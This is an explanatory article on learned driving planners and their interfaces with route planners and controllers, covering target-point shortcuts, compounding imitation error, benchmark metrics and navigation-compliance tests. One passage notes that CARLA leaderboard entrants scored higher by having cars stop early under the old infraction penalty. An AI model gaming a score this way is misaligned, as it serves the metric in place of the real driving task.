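# Safety of a learned driving planner placed between a separate route planner and a low-level controller

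## The route planner, the learned planner and the controller

Self-driving software has traditionally been a pipeline of separate modules that detect objects, locate the car on a map, plan its motion and steer. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Stanley, which won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a US government race for driverless vehicles, with software made up of around thirty modules in six layers. Engineers can trace a malfunction in such a pipeline to the module that caused it. But they have to decide in advance what each module passes on, and later modules cannot recover what earlier ones left out. In end-to-end driving, the main alternative, a neural network makes the driving decisions and learns from examples which information matters.

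Most driving systems with a learned planner place that neural network between a conventional route planner and a conventional low-level controller. The route planner searches a map for a route to the destination and passes guidance to the network. The network turns sensor data and that guidance into a motion plan for the next few seconds. The controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. In *TransFuser* (2022), a widely copied design for a simulated car, a global planner supplies sparse goal locations as GPS coordinates, the network predicts where the car should be next, and a separate controller operates the pedals and steering wheel.

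An interface is what one component passes to the next. It includes the data format, the timing, the coordinate frame and any unstated assumptions built into each component about the other.

### From the map to the route guidance

A route planner treats the road network as a graph, with junctions as nodes and stretches of road as edges. Each edge has a weight, such as its length or travel time, and a search algorithm finds the route with the lowest total weight. A common choice is A*, which always extends the partial route with the lowest sum of weight so far and estimated weight to the goal. *Cognitive TransFuser* (2023) builds on earlier work that took its goal locations from an A* search in CARLA, the open-source driving simulator used for most controlled experiments on these systems.

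The search returns a long list of points, and the learned planner usually receives very little of it. It gets either a target point, which is a position on the route in coordinates relative to the car, or a navigation command, which is a discrete instruction such as "turn left". The rules of the CARLA simulator's public competition, *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, provide both. The route is a list of positions, each paired with one of six commands: follow the lane, change lane left or right, or go left, right or straight at the intersection. Consecutive positions can be hundreds of metres apart, and the rules warn entrants not to rely on them as their main means of navigation. On the routes used in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023), the spacing was about 30 m on average and at most 50 m.

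*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) describes how the test software for the CARLA leaderboard interpolates the sparse route positions into a line of points roughly 1 m apart and labels each point with a command. At every simulator tick, 20 times a second, the software outputs one point and its label. The point and the command therefore depend on the same index into the list, and a poor choice of index degrades both.

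The point also has to change coordinate frame on the way. It starts in a map frame, fixed to the ground, and the network needs it in a frame fixed to the car:

p_car = R⁻¹ (p_map − x)

Here x is the car's position on the map and R is the rotation matrix for its heading, so an error in either shifts the point. Code that mixes left-handed and right-handed coordinate systems can also mirror left and right. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), who introduced the CARLA benchmark *Bench2Drive*, note that CARLA uses a left-handed system, while nuScenes, a common dataset of real driving, uses a right-handed one. They add that CARLA's compass reading needs a quarter-turn correction and in rare cases is not a valid number.

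Neither a command nor a target point gives the planner the whole route. A command contains no geometry, and *LEAD* (2025) argues that a single target point does not fully specify where the car should go. A target point's geometry also creates a risk, because a network can learn to steer straight at the point instead of along the road.

### From sensor data to a plan

The learned planner combines this guidance with sensor data. *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes an early and influential system, built for CARLA, that took as input one forward-facing camera image of 384 by 160 pixels, the car's speed and a navigation command. Later systems add more cameras and often lidar, a laser range scanner.

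A learned planner usually outputs waypoints, the car's planned future positions at fixed time intervals, such as every half second. Some newer planners output the path and a target speed separately, which avoids certain ambiguities of waypoints. A plan's format gives little indication of whether a car could drive it. In the nuPlan benchmark, a plan is a sequence of positions and headings. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) state in *Towards learning-based planning* that the planner need not respect the car's kinematics, which they leave to the controller.

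Coordinate frames also matter for the network's output. Chen and colleagues' planner predicts waypoints as positions in the camera image, and a fixed formula projects them onto the ground around the car. The formula assumes the ground is flat, so the network does not have to estimate depth. On a slope, the formula places the waypoints at the wrong distance.

The components also run at different rates. In *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a miniature car's driving network runs 10 times a second and its speed controller 100 times a second, so the controller runs about ten cycles per plan. The median delay from camera capture to actuation was 59.5 ms, and 5% of cycles took longer than 118.7 ms. Larger networks can be far slower. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that on a real vehicle, the planner DriveVA took a median of 1.50 s from the exposure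 of its newest camera frame to the finished plan, against a deadline of 1.2 s. A car moving at 5 m/s covers 7.5 m in 1.50 s. The measurements also showed that the delay is longer than the network's computing time, because images take time to arrive and plans take time to send.

### From the plan to steering, throttle and brake

The simplest common controller is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. It measures an error e, such as target speed minus actual speed, and computes a command u:

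u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(τ) dτ + Kd · de(t)/dt

The first term of a PID controller responds to the present error. The second responds to the error accumulated over time and so removes a small persistent shortfall, for instance on a hill. The third responds to the error's rate of change and damps overshoot. Engineers tune the three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd, by trial. *Beyond Planning* (2026) lists the alternatives in use: geometric trackers, which steer toward a point on the path; linear-quadratic regulators (LQR), which choose commands to minimise a weighted sum of error and control effort; and model predictive control, which simulates the car a short time ahead and picks the best sequence of commands.

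Chen and colleagues used two independent PID controllers, and their design shows how much interpretation happens at this hand-over. The network supplies positions. The speed has to come from their spacing:

v* = (1/K) Σ ‖w_k − w_(k−1)‖ / δt

K is the number of waypoints, δt is the time between them, and w_0 is the car's position. The first PID controller sets the throttle to reduce the gap between v* and the current speed. It ignores negative throttle values, and the car brakes only when v* falls below 2.0 km/h. A plan that slows the car from 30 to 10 km/h therefore makes it coast without braking.

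For steering, the controller fits a circular arc to all the waypoints by least squares, which averages out errors in single points. It then picks a point p on the arc and computes the target steering angle:

s* = arctan(p_y / p_x)

with p_x the distance ahead and p_y the distance to the side. The point p lies next to the second waypoint when the command is to follow the road or go straight, next to the third for a right turn and next to the fourth for a left turn.

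In an example with invented numbers, the car drives at 4 m/s and the network outputs four waypoints half a second apart. Their positions, in metres ahead of the car and to its left, are (2.5, 0.2), (4.9, 0.6), (7.3, 1.4) and (9.6, 2.4).

- Target speed. The gaps between successive points, starting from the car, are 2.51, 2.43, 2.53 and 2.51 m. The average is about 2.5 m per half second, so v* is 5.0 m/s and the speed error is 1.0 m/s.
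- Throttle. Take gains of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, an accumulated error of 0.5, and an error of 1.1 m/s one step (0.1 s) earlier. The command is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (1.0 − 1.1)/0.1 = 0.5, or half throttle.
- Steering. The waypoints lie close to a circle of 20 m radius. If the command is "turn left", the controller aims near the fourth waypoint, and the angle is arctan(2.4/9.6), about 14°. If the command is "follow the lane", it aims near the second, and the angle is arctan(0.6/4.9), about 7°.

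The same plan therefore produces twice the steering angle under one command as under the other. Because the route instruction goes to both the network and the controller, a wrong instruction can do harm in either.

A tenth of a second later, the car has moved about 0.4 m and a new camera image arrives. The coordinate frame moves with the car, so the waypoint that was 9.6 m ahead is now about 9.2 m ahead. The network then plans again from the new image. Many systems use only the start of each plan. In the cycle described in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), the controller derives a sequence of commands from the waypoints and applies the first one, then the network plans again from the car's new position.

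### Imitation and compounding error

Most learned planners start out by imitation learning. Engineers record an expert, who may be a human driver or a program with access to the simulator's internal state, and collect pairs of an observation o and the motion y that followed. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the training objective as

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ L(y_i, π_θ(o_i))

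where π_θ is the network with parameters θ and the loss L measures how far its plan lies from the expert's. For Chen and colleagues the loss was the absolute distance between predicted and recorded waypoints.

The recordings contain only the situations that the expert's own driving led to. If the expert always kept to the middle of the lane, the network has no examples of how to return from the edge. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses how mistakes can then build up. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits. Over T steps, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes, compared with Tε if one mistake did not lead to others. At each step there is a chance ε of a first mistake, which can take the imitator somewhere unfamiliar, where it may go wrong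 at every remaining step. With ε at 0.001 and 100 steps (ten seconds at ten decisions a second), that is 10 mistakes rather than 0.1. This is a worst case. If a competent driver could recover from any single mistake within a few steps, and the policy performs well in the situations it reaches itself, the total penalty for its mistakes grows only in proportion to T.

That condition suggests the remedy that Ross and colleagues call DAgger, for dataset aggregation. The learner drives, the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the correct action, and training repeats on the enlarged dataset. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of training in CARLA, where a camera-based network learned to copy a teacher network that had access to the true map. On a navigation test in an unseen town, the success rate was 16% without it and 64% with it. Training the student on what the teacher would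 do under every possible command, not only the current one, raised the rate to 96% on its own, and the two methods together reached 100%. The routes were easy by present standards. Current systems often add a second training stage, which may use reinforcement learning (rewards for safe and comfortable driving) or comparisons between better and worse plans.

*Beyond Planning* notes that training usually stops at the planner's output and leaves out the controller, although a few research systems extend it through a simplified model of the vehicle. An imitation loss of zero would mean that the plan matches the expert's, but not necessarily that the car follows the plan.

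### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Open-loop testing compares plans with recorded driving. It takes few resources and is repeatable, but the network's plans are never carried out. In closed-loop testing the system drives, and each decision affects what the sensors record next. For safety, this is mostly done in simulation.

Open-loop tests, which compare a plan with a recording of an expert's driving, can disagree badly with closed-loop tests, in which the planner does the driving. Jia and colleagues tested two learned planners, UniAD and VAD, both ways. UniAD's plans were closer to the expert's, with an average error of 0.73 m against VAD's 0.91 m, but VAD drove slightly better. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared seven systems in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* and found no significant relation between open-loop error and closed-loop driving (rank correlation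 −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving). Distance from a recording is a poor measure of driving partly because a safe plan can differ from what the human did.

Four test environments recur in this field.

- CARLA renders a synthetic town, simulates its traffic and responds to the car at every step.
- Bench2Drive, built on CARLA, has 220 routes of about 150 m, each with one of 44 scenarios, such as a car cutting in.
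- nuPlan combines 1,282 hours of real driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore with a closed-loop simulator. The planner under test typically receives a list of surrounding objects instead of camera images, and an LQR controller and a simplified vehicle model carry out its plan.
- NAVSIM is a middle ground. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the network receives real sensor data and plans once, and a simulated car follows that plan for four seconds while the other traffic moves as it did in the recording. A second version, presented in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), also tests the planner from synthetic viewpoints that stand in for deviations from the recorded drive.

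NAVSIM scores collisions, road departures and progress instead of distance from the human's path. Wang and colleagues found that its ranking of eight systems agreed well with Bench2Drive's (rank correlation 0.90), though eight is a small sample. They also list the conversion of plans into control commands as a source of error that Bench2Drive has and NAVSIM lacks. NAVSIM does run a controller, but its idealised car has no tyre slip, so some plans score better than they would in a more detailed simulation.

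CARLA's main metric is the driving score, the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions. In Bench2Drive, the penalty is the product of one factor per infraction, such as 0.7 for running a red light. Jia and colleagues give the example of three drives that each complete 90% of a route but run zero, one and two red lights; they score 90, 63 and 44.1. The CARLA leaderboard dropped this rule in March 2025. CARLA explained that entrants had found they could score higher by stopping early, because each further metre risked a larger loss than it could gain. The penalty is now 1/(1 + Σ c·n), where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is that type's coefficient, 0.4 for a red light, so the same three drives would score 90, 64.3 and 50. A wrong turn may not end a drive immediately, because the leaderboard stops the car only when it is more than 30 m off the route.

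Driving scores on Bench2Drive have risen quickly. The best system Jia and colleagues tested in 2024 scored about 43, while TransFuser v6, the planner presented in *LEAD*, scored 95. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reran TransFuser v6, it scored 94.5 and completed 86% of routes without an infraction, so about one short route in seven was left unfinished or had an infraction.

### Sound parts, unsafe chain

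Engineers can specify and test each component separately. A route planner should return a legal and efficient route, a learned planner should produce plans close to an expert's, and a controller should follow a reference within some tolerance. A system can meet all of these requirements and still drive dangerously, because they leave out the assumptions built into each component about the others. For example, the learned planner may have been trained with target points 5 m ahead but receive them 60 m ahead when deployed, or the controller may receive a plan that is already a second old.

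A controller can spin a car when it follows a braking plan that the car cannot carry out. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to drive in a simulator built from reconstructed real scenes. The simulator's controller tracks planned positions, measures only the error in position, and puts no penalty on steering. The developers first passed openpilot's plans to it unaltered, with nothing to limit them to what the brakes could do. Some plans called for stronger braking than the brakes could deliver, so the car could not slow enough to match the planned positions. The controller then steered to reduce the position error until the car spun, although the plans contained no swerve. This happened in 32 of 433 test scenes.

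## When the planner steers straight for the route marker

A learned planner guided by a target point may steer straight at the point instead of following the road to it, cutting a corner even when the route is correct and the road is clearly visible. This is called the target-point shortcut. In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that usually accompanies the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. A network that relies on a shortcut does well until it meets a situation where the cue leads to the wrong answer.

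### Why the network learns to aim at the point

Jaeger and colleagues trace this behaviour to the training data. CARLA's target points lie in the centre of the lane, and the expert always drives through them, so the direction to the point is usually close to the direction the expert is about to take. On a straight road the two are identical. On a gentle bend with a radius of 100 m, the straight line to a point 10 m ahead is at most about 13 cm from the lane centre, so the imitation loss barely penalises it.

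A planner can work out the course of the road from a camera image of 256 by 1,024 pixels and a lidar scan, or it can steer toward the target point, which is just two numbers. To see how heavily a network relies on the target point, Jaeger and colleagues trained a version whose decoder, which produces the plan, received the point as one item in a list alongside the encoded scene. The decoder put 25% of its attention on that item, 16.5 times what the item would get if attention were spread evenly. Their final model steered to the same side as the target point 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the expert. But that comparison ignores steering angles below 1°, so it leaves out the moments just before a corner, when the car should go straight on and the point already lies to one side.

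Some developers take the target point from the recording itself, which ties it even more closely to the driver's path. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an entry to a driving challenge in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes. In training, the target point is the first position on the recorded car's future path that is at least 25 m away. If the clip ends before the car gets that far, the developers use the last recorded position, which reveals where the car stopped. A target point from a map never contains this information. The developers trained their challenge entry on such clips but left them out of a later experiment.

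### Near the point and far from it

Suppose a car on a straight road has drifted 1 m to the left of the lane's centre. If the target point is 5 m ahead, it lies arctan(1/5), or about 11°, to the right, and a car that steers toward it returns to the centre within 5 m. If the point is 30 m ahead, the angle is only 2° and the correction is slow. Either way, the car is in the middle of the lane when it reaches the point, which removes any accumulated steering error. In CARLA this happens about every 30 m.

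Now put the car in the middle of its lane, 15 m before a right-angle corner to the left, with the target point 15 m beyond the corner. In the car's frame, the point is 15 m ahead and 15 m to the left:

θ = arctan(15/15) = 45°

The road still runs straight ahead, at 0°. After 5 m of driving, a car that follows the straight line is 3.5 m to the left of its lane's centre, which is about the width of a lane. Where traffic keeps to the right, that puts the car in the oncoming lane. The line passes 10.6 m from the corner, so a car that kept to it would probably leave the road.

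A competent driver goes straight for most of those 15 m, while the point swings further to the side. Five metres before the corner, it lies at arctan(15/5), or 72°. The correct steering is close to zero at both 45° and 72°, then large a few metres later. The target point alone does not determine when to turn, so the network has to find the corner with its sensors.

A car passes through both situations between two target points, so steering straight for the next point can correct the car's position at one end of the stretch and put the car in danger at the other. How often each happens depends on the spacing of the points. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that UniAD and VAD drove better when the test software picked target points the same way as in the training data.

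### Target points against commands

The best CARLA planners of the early 2020s finished most of their routes, which were about 1.5 km long. The theory of imitation learning suggested they would do worse, because they learned from fixed recordings and had no practice in returning to the lane, so small steering errors should have compounded.

To find out why, Jaeger and colleagues trained one version of TransFuser with target points and another with navigation commands in 2023. They trained both in six CARLA towns and tested them on 16 routes in two other towns, averaging over three training runs with three evaluations each. The car completed 84% of the route on average with target points and 56% with commands. The target-point version never strayed from the route, while the command version did so 0.86 times per kilometre.

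Some of the gap may come from wrong turns rather than drift, since a wrong turn also counts as a route deviation and a point beyond a junction specifies the exit more exactly than "turn left" does. Jaeger and colleagues tried to teach the command version to recover by adding training images from a shifted and rotated camera, but its route completion stayed about the same, at 54%. They conclude that the car recovers because the target point reveals the position of the lane's centre.

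More direct evidence came from forcing the car off its lane. TransFuser and LAV, another CARLA planner, both planned a path toward the nearest target point, although their training data contained no such situations. In another test, Jaeger and colleagues steered the car onto the sidewalk. TransFuser and a third planner, TCP, drove back to the lane, while the command version of TransFuser got stuck. These are a few staged scenes, with no count of how often the car recovered, but they show it recovering toward the target point.

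The same study also found that steering toward the target point can be harmful. At night in an unfamiliar town, with the target point beyond a turn, TransFuser and TCP planned paths into the opposing lane. TransFuser maps the surrounding road as a side task, and its map was quite accurate at that moment. Better perception would not have helped it much, because it planned across the road's edge despite having a usable estimate of where the road was.

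The effect does not depend on TransFuser's design. Jaeger and colleagues repeated the comparison with AIM, a simpler planner that uses no lidar, and route completion was 86% with target points and 50% with commands. AIM's driving score was nearly the same, however, at 26 with target points and 27 with commands, because the extra infractions with target points cancelled the gain in route completion.

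### A decoder that keeps spatial detail, and shifted views

If TransFuser perceived the road accurately, that information must have been lost on the way to the plan. Jaeger and colleagues suspected global average pooling. The encoder produces an 8 by 8 grid of features, in which each cell describes one patch of ground around the car, and the pooling averages all 64 cells into one. The decoder can then hardly use the locations of things around the car, but it still receives the exact coordinates of the target point.

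Replacing the averaging with a transformer decoder, which reads the 64 cells separately and keeps track of their positions, raised route completion in the unseen towns from 84% to 93%. Collisions with static objects such as poles fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. CARLA places such objects only outside the lanes, so the car kept to its lane more reliably.

Adding shifted training views to the new decoder reduced static collisions further, to 0.10 per kilometre. During data collection, a second camera moved up to 1 m sideways and turned up to 5° at random at every step, and the network trained on its images half the time. The label for a shifted image was still the expert's original path along the lane's centre, expressed from the shifted position. A controller that follows this label steers back to the centre, even though no expert drove that recovery. The network learns to recover only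 from errors no larger than those in training, which don't include a car 3 m off its lane.

The driving score in the unseen towns rose from 39 to 43 with the new decoder and then to 49 with shifted views. Separate training runs of the same design differed by 6 to 9 points, so these gains are less certain than the fall in collisions. On a benchmark in the training towns, the same two changes raised the score from 40 to 57 and then to 66, well beyond the variation between runs.

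All of this driving was below 35 km/h, on lanes without parked or broken-down vehicles, and with a filter that kept the car's position error under about 0.1 m. The shortcut's benefit depends on that small position error, because when a car steers straight for the marker, any error in the map or in its estimated position carries over into its path.

### The shortcut survives a better decoder

These experiments produced TransFuser++, a planner with the spatial decoder and the shifted views. *LEAD* starts from its later version, TransFuser v5, and reports that the shortcut was still there. When the planner learned from better demonstrations, two kinds of failure stood out even in clear weather, on open roads and in light traffic.

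- When the target point was far away or in an odd place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the plan fell apart into disconnected points that no controller could use.
- When the target point was in the next lane, the car steered hard toward it and ignored other vehicles and obstacles. It did the same when the point lay inside a static obstacle.

Jaeger and colleagues could not have observed a car steering toward a point inside an obstacle, because their lanes had no obstacles. The lane-change case also shows why a better view of the scene is not enough. The point is in the right place, but the car has to wait for a gap, and the point's coordinates do not indicate when to go.

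*LEAD* attributes this behavior to the order in which the network receives its information. In TransFuser v5, a set of queries, one for each point of the planned path, gathers information about the scene through six decoder layers. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network with an internal memory, then refines the path. The GRU has one layer and 64 hidden units, compared with 256 dimensions in the decoder, and its memory starts with the target point. The target point therefore enters at the last and narrowest stage, after the network has processed the scene. The planner has little capacity left at that stage to weigh the point against a parked car, and it tends to steer toward the point.

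The fix removed the GRU and fed the target point into the decoder alongside the scene features. A further change replaced the single target point with three, the previous, current and next points on the route. The planner also switches to the next point earlier. The driving scores below are averages over three training runs, with ± showing the spread between runs. Longest6 v2 is a CARLA benchmark of 36 routes of about 2 km each.

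| Planner | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| With GRU, one target point | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
| Without GRU, one target point | 40.70 ± 2.86 | 87.26 ± 0.47 |
| Without GRU, three target points | 42.13 ± 0.75 | 89.29 ± 0.45 |

Removing the GRU brought the larger gain on the long routes, mostly because the plans no longer failed when a target point was distant or oddly placed. The same experiment also moved the target point to an earlier stage and rescaled its coordinates, so the gain can't be attributed to removing the GRU alone. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) provides some separate support for removing it. Across nine combinations of plan format and output stage, tested on a CARLA planner that reads a list of objects instead of images, a plain linear layer generally led to better driving than a GRU.

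The gain from three route points is small on Longest6 v2, at 1.4 points against a spread of up to 2.9, but clearer on Bench2Drive. In the corner example from earlier, suppose the previous point is 15 m behind the car, the current one is 15 m ahead and 15 m to the left, and the next is 15 m ahead and 45 m to the left. The current point alone fits a diagonal road, a long curve or a sharp corner. The previous point suggests that the present road runs straight ahead, and the other two lie on a line at right angles to it. If both roads are straight, they meet at a corner 15 m ahead. Three points also help when the current one is only 2 or 3 m away and gives almost no information about the path beyond it.

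### The cost of a weaker shortcut

Most infractions became rarer with each of these changes, but route deviations became more frequent. *LEAD* attributes the increase to the weaker shortcut, since the new planner steers back toward the target point less strongly than the old one when it strays. The changes make the car better at avoiding obstacles and staying on the road, but they also weaken the mechanism that corrected its drift, and nothing in the training data makes up for the loss.

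Results on CARLA's Town13, with routes of about 12 km and no training data from the town, fit this account. TransFuser v6, the planner with these changes, completed 39.7% of the route, against 50.2% for v5. It still had the higher driving score, 3.5 against 1.1, because it committed far fewer infractions per kilometre. The two planners also differ in training data and sensors, so the lost distance may have other causes. Whether fewer infractions are worth the lost distance also depends on what the score counts, since leaving the route in CARLA lowers the score without harming anyone, but a real car that leaves its route is still in traffic.

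The old design had another fault that appeared only off the route. The GRU used the target point to predict the path, which determined the steering, but a separate part of the network predicted the target speed without using the point. The recordings contain only cars on their route, where steering and speed agree because the expert chose both. When the car strayed, it steered sharply toward the point, but the speed prediction didn't account for the turn.

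As a hypothetical example, suppose a car has strayed from its route and its target point is 8 m ahead and 6 m to the side. A circular arc to that point has a radius of 8.3 m. If the speed output is still 8 m/s, as on a clear straight road, the turn requires a sideways acceleration of 8²/8.3, or 7.7 m/s², close to the grip limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. At 3 m/s it would require 1.1 m/s². Each output is reasonable for some situation, but a controller that tracks both cannot detect that they are for different situations. Feeding the point into the shared decoder lets it influence speed as well as steering, but the training data still contains no off-route examples from which the network could learn the right speed.

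Gerstenecker and colleagues found a related shortcut that affects speed. When their planner has to pass an obstacle with oncoming traffic, it treats the car's own rotation as a sign that the road is clear. They turned the car by hand in four such scenarios, and at about 10 to 15° the predicted speed jumped to normal driving speed, regardless of oncoming traffic. The expert in the recordings began to turn only when the road was free, and the dataset held only successful drives, so the training data had no examples of a car that had begun to pull out and should have stopped. Training on shifted and rotated positions reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Any error that turns the car toward an obstacle's free side, including steering too eagerly at a target point in the next lane, could trigger the same jump in speed.

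### Turns outside CARLA

CARLA's roads and routes are tidy, so the shortcut may matter more or less elsewhere. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on 269 ordinary turns of about 90° in AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, which reconstruct real driving scenes. One planner, garage, descends from TransFuser and takes three target points, 40, 60 and 80 m along the route. It passed 54% of the turns in AlpaSim, 41% in Odyssey and 51% in HUGSIM. An earlier version trained without target points passed 47%, 22% and 23%. Most of the difference came from choosing the exit. Without a route, the car went straight on or turned the wrong way at 39% of the starts in HUGSIM.

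Target points clearly help, but about half the turns still failed. Poorly placed points do not seem to be the main reason. Gao and colleagues took 12 turns that garage had failed in AlpaSim and moved its target points exactly onto the human driver's path. Six then succeeded, but so did four in a control that only delivered the points 0.2 s late.

A cut corner also does not prove that a planner is steering for its target point. When garage left the road or hit something in HUGSIM, the car was more than 0.5 m inside the human's path in 71% of cases, which is what the shortcut would produce. But the figure was 81% for UniAD and 67% for DrivoR, which both receive a turn command instead of a target point. Planners cut corners for other reasons too, so attributing a cut corner to the shortcut requires moving the target point and checking how the plan changes.

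### Teaching recovery without teaching the shortcut again

If the shortcut no longer corrects drift, the planner has to learn to do so from the road itself. *LEAD* suggests training on situations the planner reaches by its own driving, as DAgger does. Gao and colleagues tried this with openpilot's lane-keeping model, which its developers never meant for turns at junctions. Training first on recorded drives and then on the model's own driving in AlpaSim raised the share of turns it passed from 19% to 76%. Without the examples from its own driving, it lost 9 to 15 points in each of the three simulators.

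They then pushed the car off its line at junctions in simulation, labelled the path back, and trained the model further on these examples. The model learned to recover from the pushes, passing 23 of 27 turns that included one, compared with 14 for a control trained equally long without the new data. On turns without a push, it did no better than the control in any simulator. In HUGSIM, which supplies a turn command but no route, its pass rate was 17 points lower than the control's.

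The model had learned to find its way back by following the route. When Gao and colleagues moved the route sideways by 1.75 m, the plan moved by 38% of that distance, compared with 17% for the control. This is a problem in Odyssey, where the route is a coarse line that often lies outside the lane at corners. On 12 turns that the original model drove cleanly, the retrained model managed 2 with Odyssey's route and 11 with a route that followed the lane. The counts are small and come from single training runs, but the difference is large. The success of shifted views in CARLA is therefore weaker evidence that a network has learned to recover by following the road, because every target point there lies in the middle of the lane and following the route would look the same.

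Gao and colleagues also made the route unreliable during this training, shifting it by up to 3 m in two of every three episodes while the label still led back to the true lane. The model's dependence on the route fell to 18%, about the same as the control's. The model kept most of its ability to recover from pushes, succeeding on 21 of 27 turns, and passed 6 of the 12 Odyssey turns with the coarse route. Across the full set of turns, though, no version trained this way did measurably better than a control trained for the same number of steps on the old data.

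## When the planner ignores or misreads the route instruction

A learned planner can also fail in the opposite way to the target-point shortcut, by following what the scene suggests and disregarding the route. For example, a planner instructed to turn right at a junction might turn left because the lane markings, the traffic and the car's own speed look like the start of a left turn. Navigation compliance is whether the planned motion follows the route instruction.

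A missed turn often only delays the trip, since the route planner can search for another way. It becomes a safety problem when the car's manoeuvre is illegal from its lane, or when another component acts on the command that the planner ignored. In Chen and colleagues' CARLA system, for example, if the command were "turn left", the controller would apply its left-turn aiming point to a plan that goes elsewhere.

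### Why the scene outweighs the command

Because a recording shows a car taking only one route through a junction, the standard NAVSIM data pair each scene with a single command, the one that matches what the driver did. Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, point out that a planner never sees the same junction with a different command, so it cannot learn what difference the command should make. The planner can also often infer the route without the command, because a driver about to turn right has usually slowed down and moved over, and the planner receives the car's speed and acceleration along with the images.

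Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Centroid Steering*, call the result conditional policy collapse. If F is the network, I the camera image, c the command and ∅ a blank command, then

F(I, c) ≈ F(I, ∅)

Ignoring the route command adds little to the planner's training loss only because the image is almost always enough to predict which way the driver went. Another explanation is that the imitation loss pulls the plan toward the typical motion for a scene, which in most recordings is following the lane. That can't be the whole cause, because the typical motion for a given image and command still depends on the command.

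The labelling of commands adds to the problem. *NAVSIM* notes that most planners tested on nuScenes get their command from the endpoint of the human's recorded path, which leaks part of the answer. About 75% of nuScenes scenes are simple straight driving, so "go straight" is usually right. NAVSIM removes the leak by deriving its commands from the map's lane graph. But Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, argue that any label based on a fixed time or distance can be wrong. In one of their examples, a car going straight on at a roundabout moves far enough sideways to be labelled "turn left". In another, a driver changes lanes to prepare for a distant turn while the label is still "go forward", so the network learns to connect that command with a lane change.

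The time horizon also affects the route command, though apparently not the plan. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares commands for 3-second and 5-second horizons on 483 real scenes. The command differed in 41 of them, but the average error of three planners changed by at most 0.03 m.

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, put the problem with hindsight labels formally. Let S be the scene, A the driver's motion and L′ a label that someone wrote after watching the drive. If the annotator had written a different label, the drive would have been the same:

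P(A | do(L′ = ℓ′), S) = P(A | S)

Here "do" means setting the label by hand. The label still predicts the motion very well because the annotator saw the motion before labelling it. Low training error on such labels is therefore weak evidence that a planner will change direction when its instruction changes, though it may still do so. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer have not yet compared planners trained on hindsight labels with planners trained on instructions recorded before the manoeuvre.

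Scoring can also favour the wrong road. NAVSIM's main metric, the PDM score, is

PDM = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC penalises collisions that are the car's fault, DAC is zero if the car leaves the drivable area, TTC checks the time to a possible collision, and C measures comfort. Only EP, the progress along the route, relates to navigation. Wu and colleagues object that EP measures distance along the nearest part of the route's centreline, so a car that goes the wrong way still gets some credit.

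In an invented example, a planner has the command "turn left" and two candidate plans. One goes straight on, smoothly and far from other traffic, with an EP of 0.4. Its score is (5 × 0.4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.75. The other turns left with full progress but passes too close to an oncoming car, so its TTC is zero and its score is (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.58. A planner that picks the candidate with the higher score will go straight on, against the command. A third candidate that waited for the oncoming car and then turned could easily score lower than going straight too, because waiting reduces progress.

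### Every command at the same junction

Wu and colleagues tested planners on every direction a junction allows. They searched the maps in NAVSIM's scenes for junctions that the car would reach within two seconds and that offered at least two directions. They counted an exit as a turn if its heading differed by more than 30°. The search gave 14,918 scenes and 34,268 combinations of scene and command. They built a route for each direction and scored thousands of possible trajectories against it. They kept 1,512 scenes, with 3,531 combinations, for testing.

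Their compliance metric, NAVI, looks at the end of a planned trajectory T:

NAVI(T) = 1 if the last waypoint lies on a lane of the commanded route, otherwise 0

The Controllability Measure (CM) combines it with the PDM score and averages over all permissible commands C′ at the junction, where T_c is the plan under command c:

CM = (1/|C′|) Σ NAVI(T_c) · PDM(T_c)

Suppose a planner always goes straight, whatever the command, at a junction where it could also turn left or right. Its PDM score might be 0.95 when the command is "straight" and 0.75 when the command is "left" or "right", an average of 0.82 across the three commands. Its CM would be 0.95/3, or 0.32.

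The NaviHydra paper tested TransFuser, the camera-only planner SSR, Hydra-MDP, and its own planner, NaviHydra. Hydra-MDP predicts scores for a fixed set of trajectories and picks the best, and NaviHydra extends it by predicting NAVI for each trajectory. The arrows show the change after adding the training junctions with alternative commands.

| Planner | NAVI | PDM score | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 62.8 → 70.2 | 68.8 → 61.8 | 49.9 → 48.6 |
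| TransFuser | 67.5 → 81.5 | 83.4 → 72.6 | 59.4 → 62.6 |
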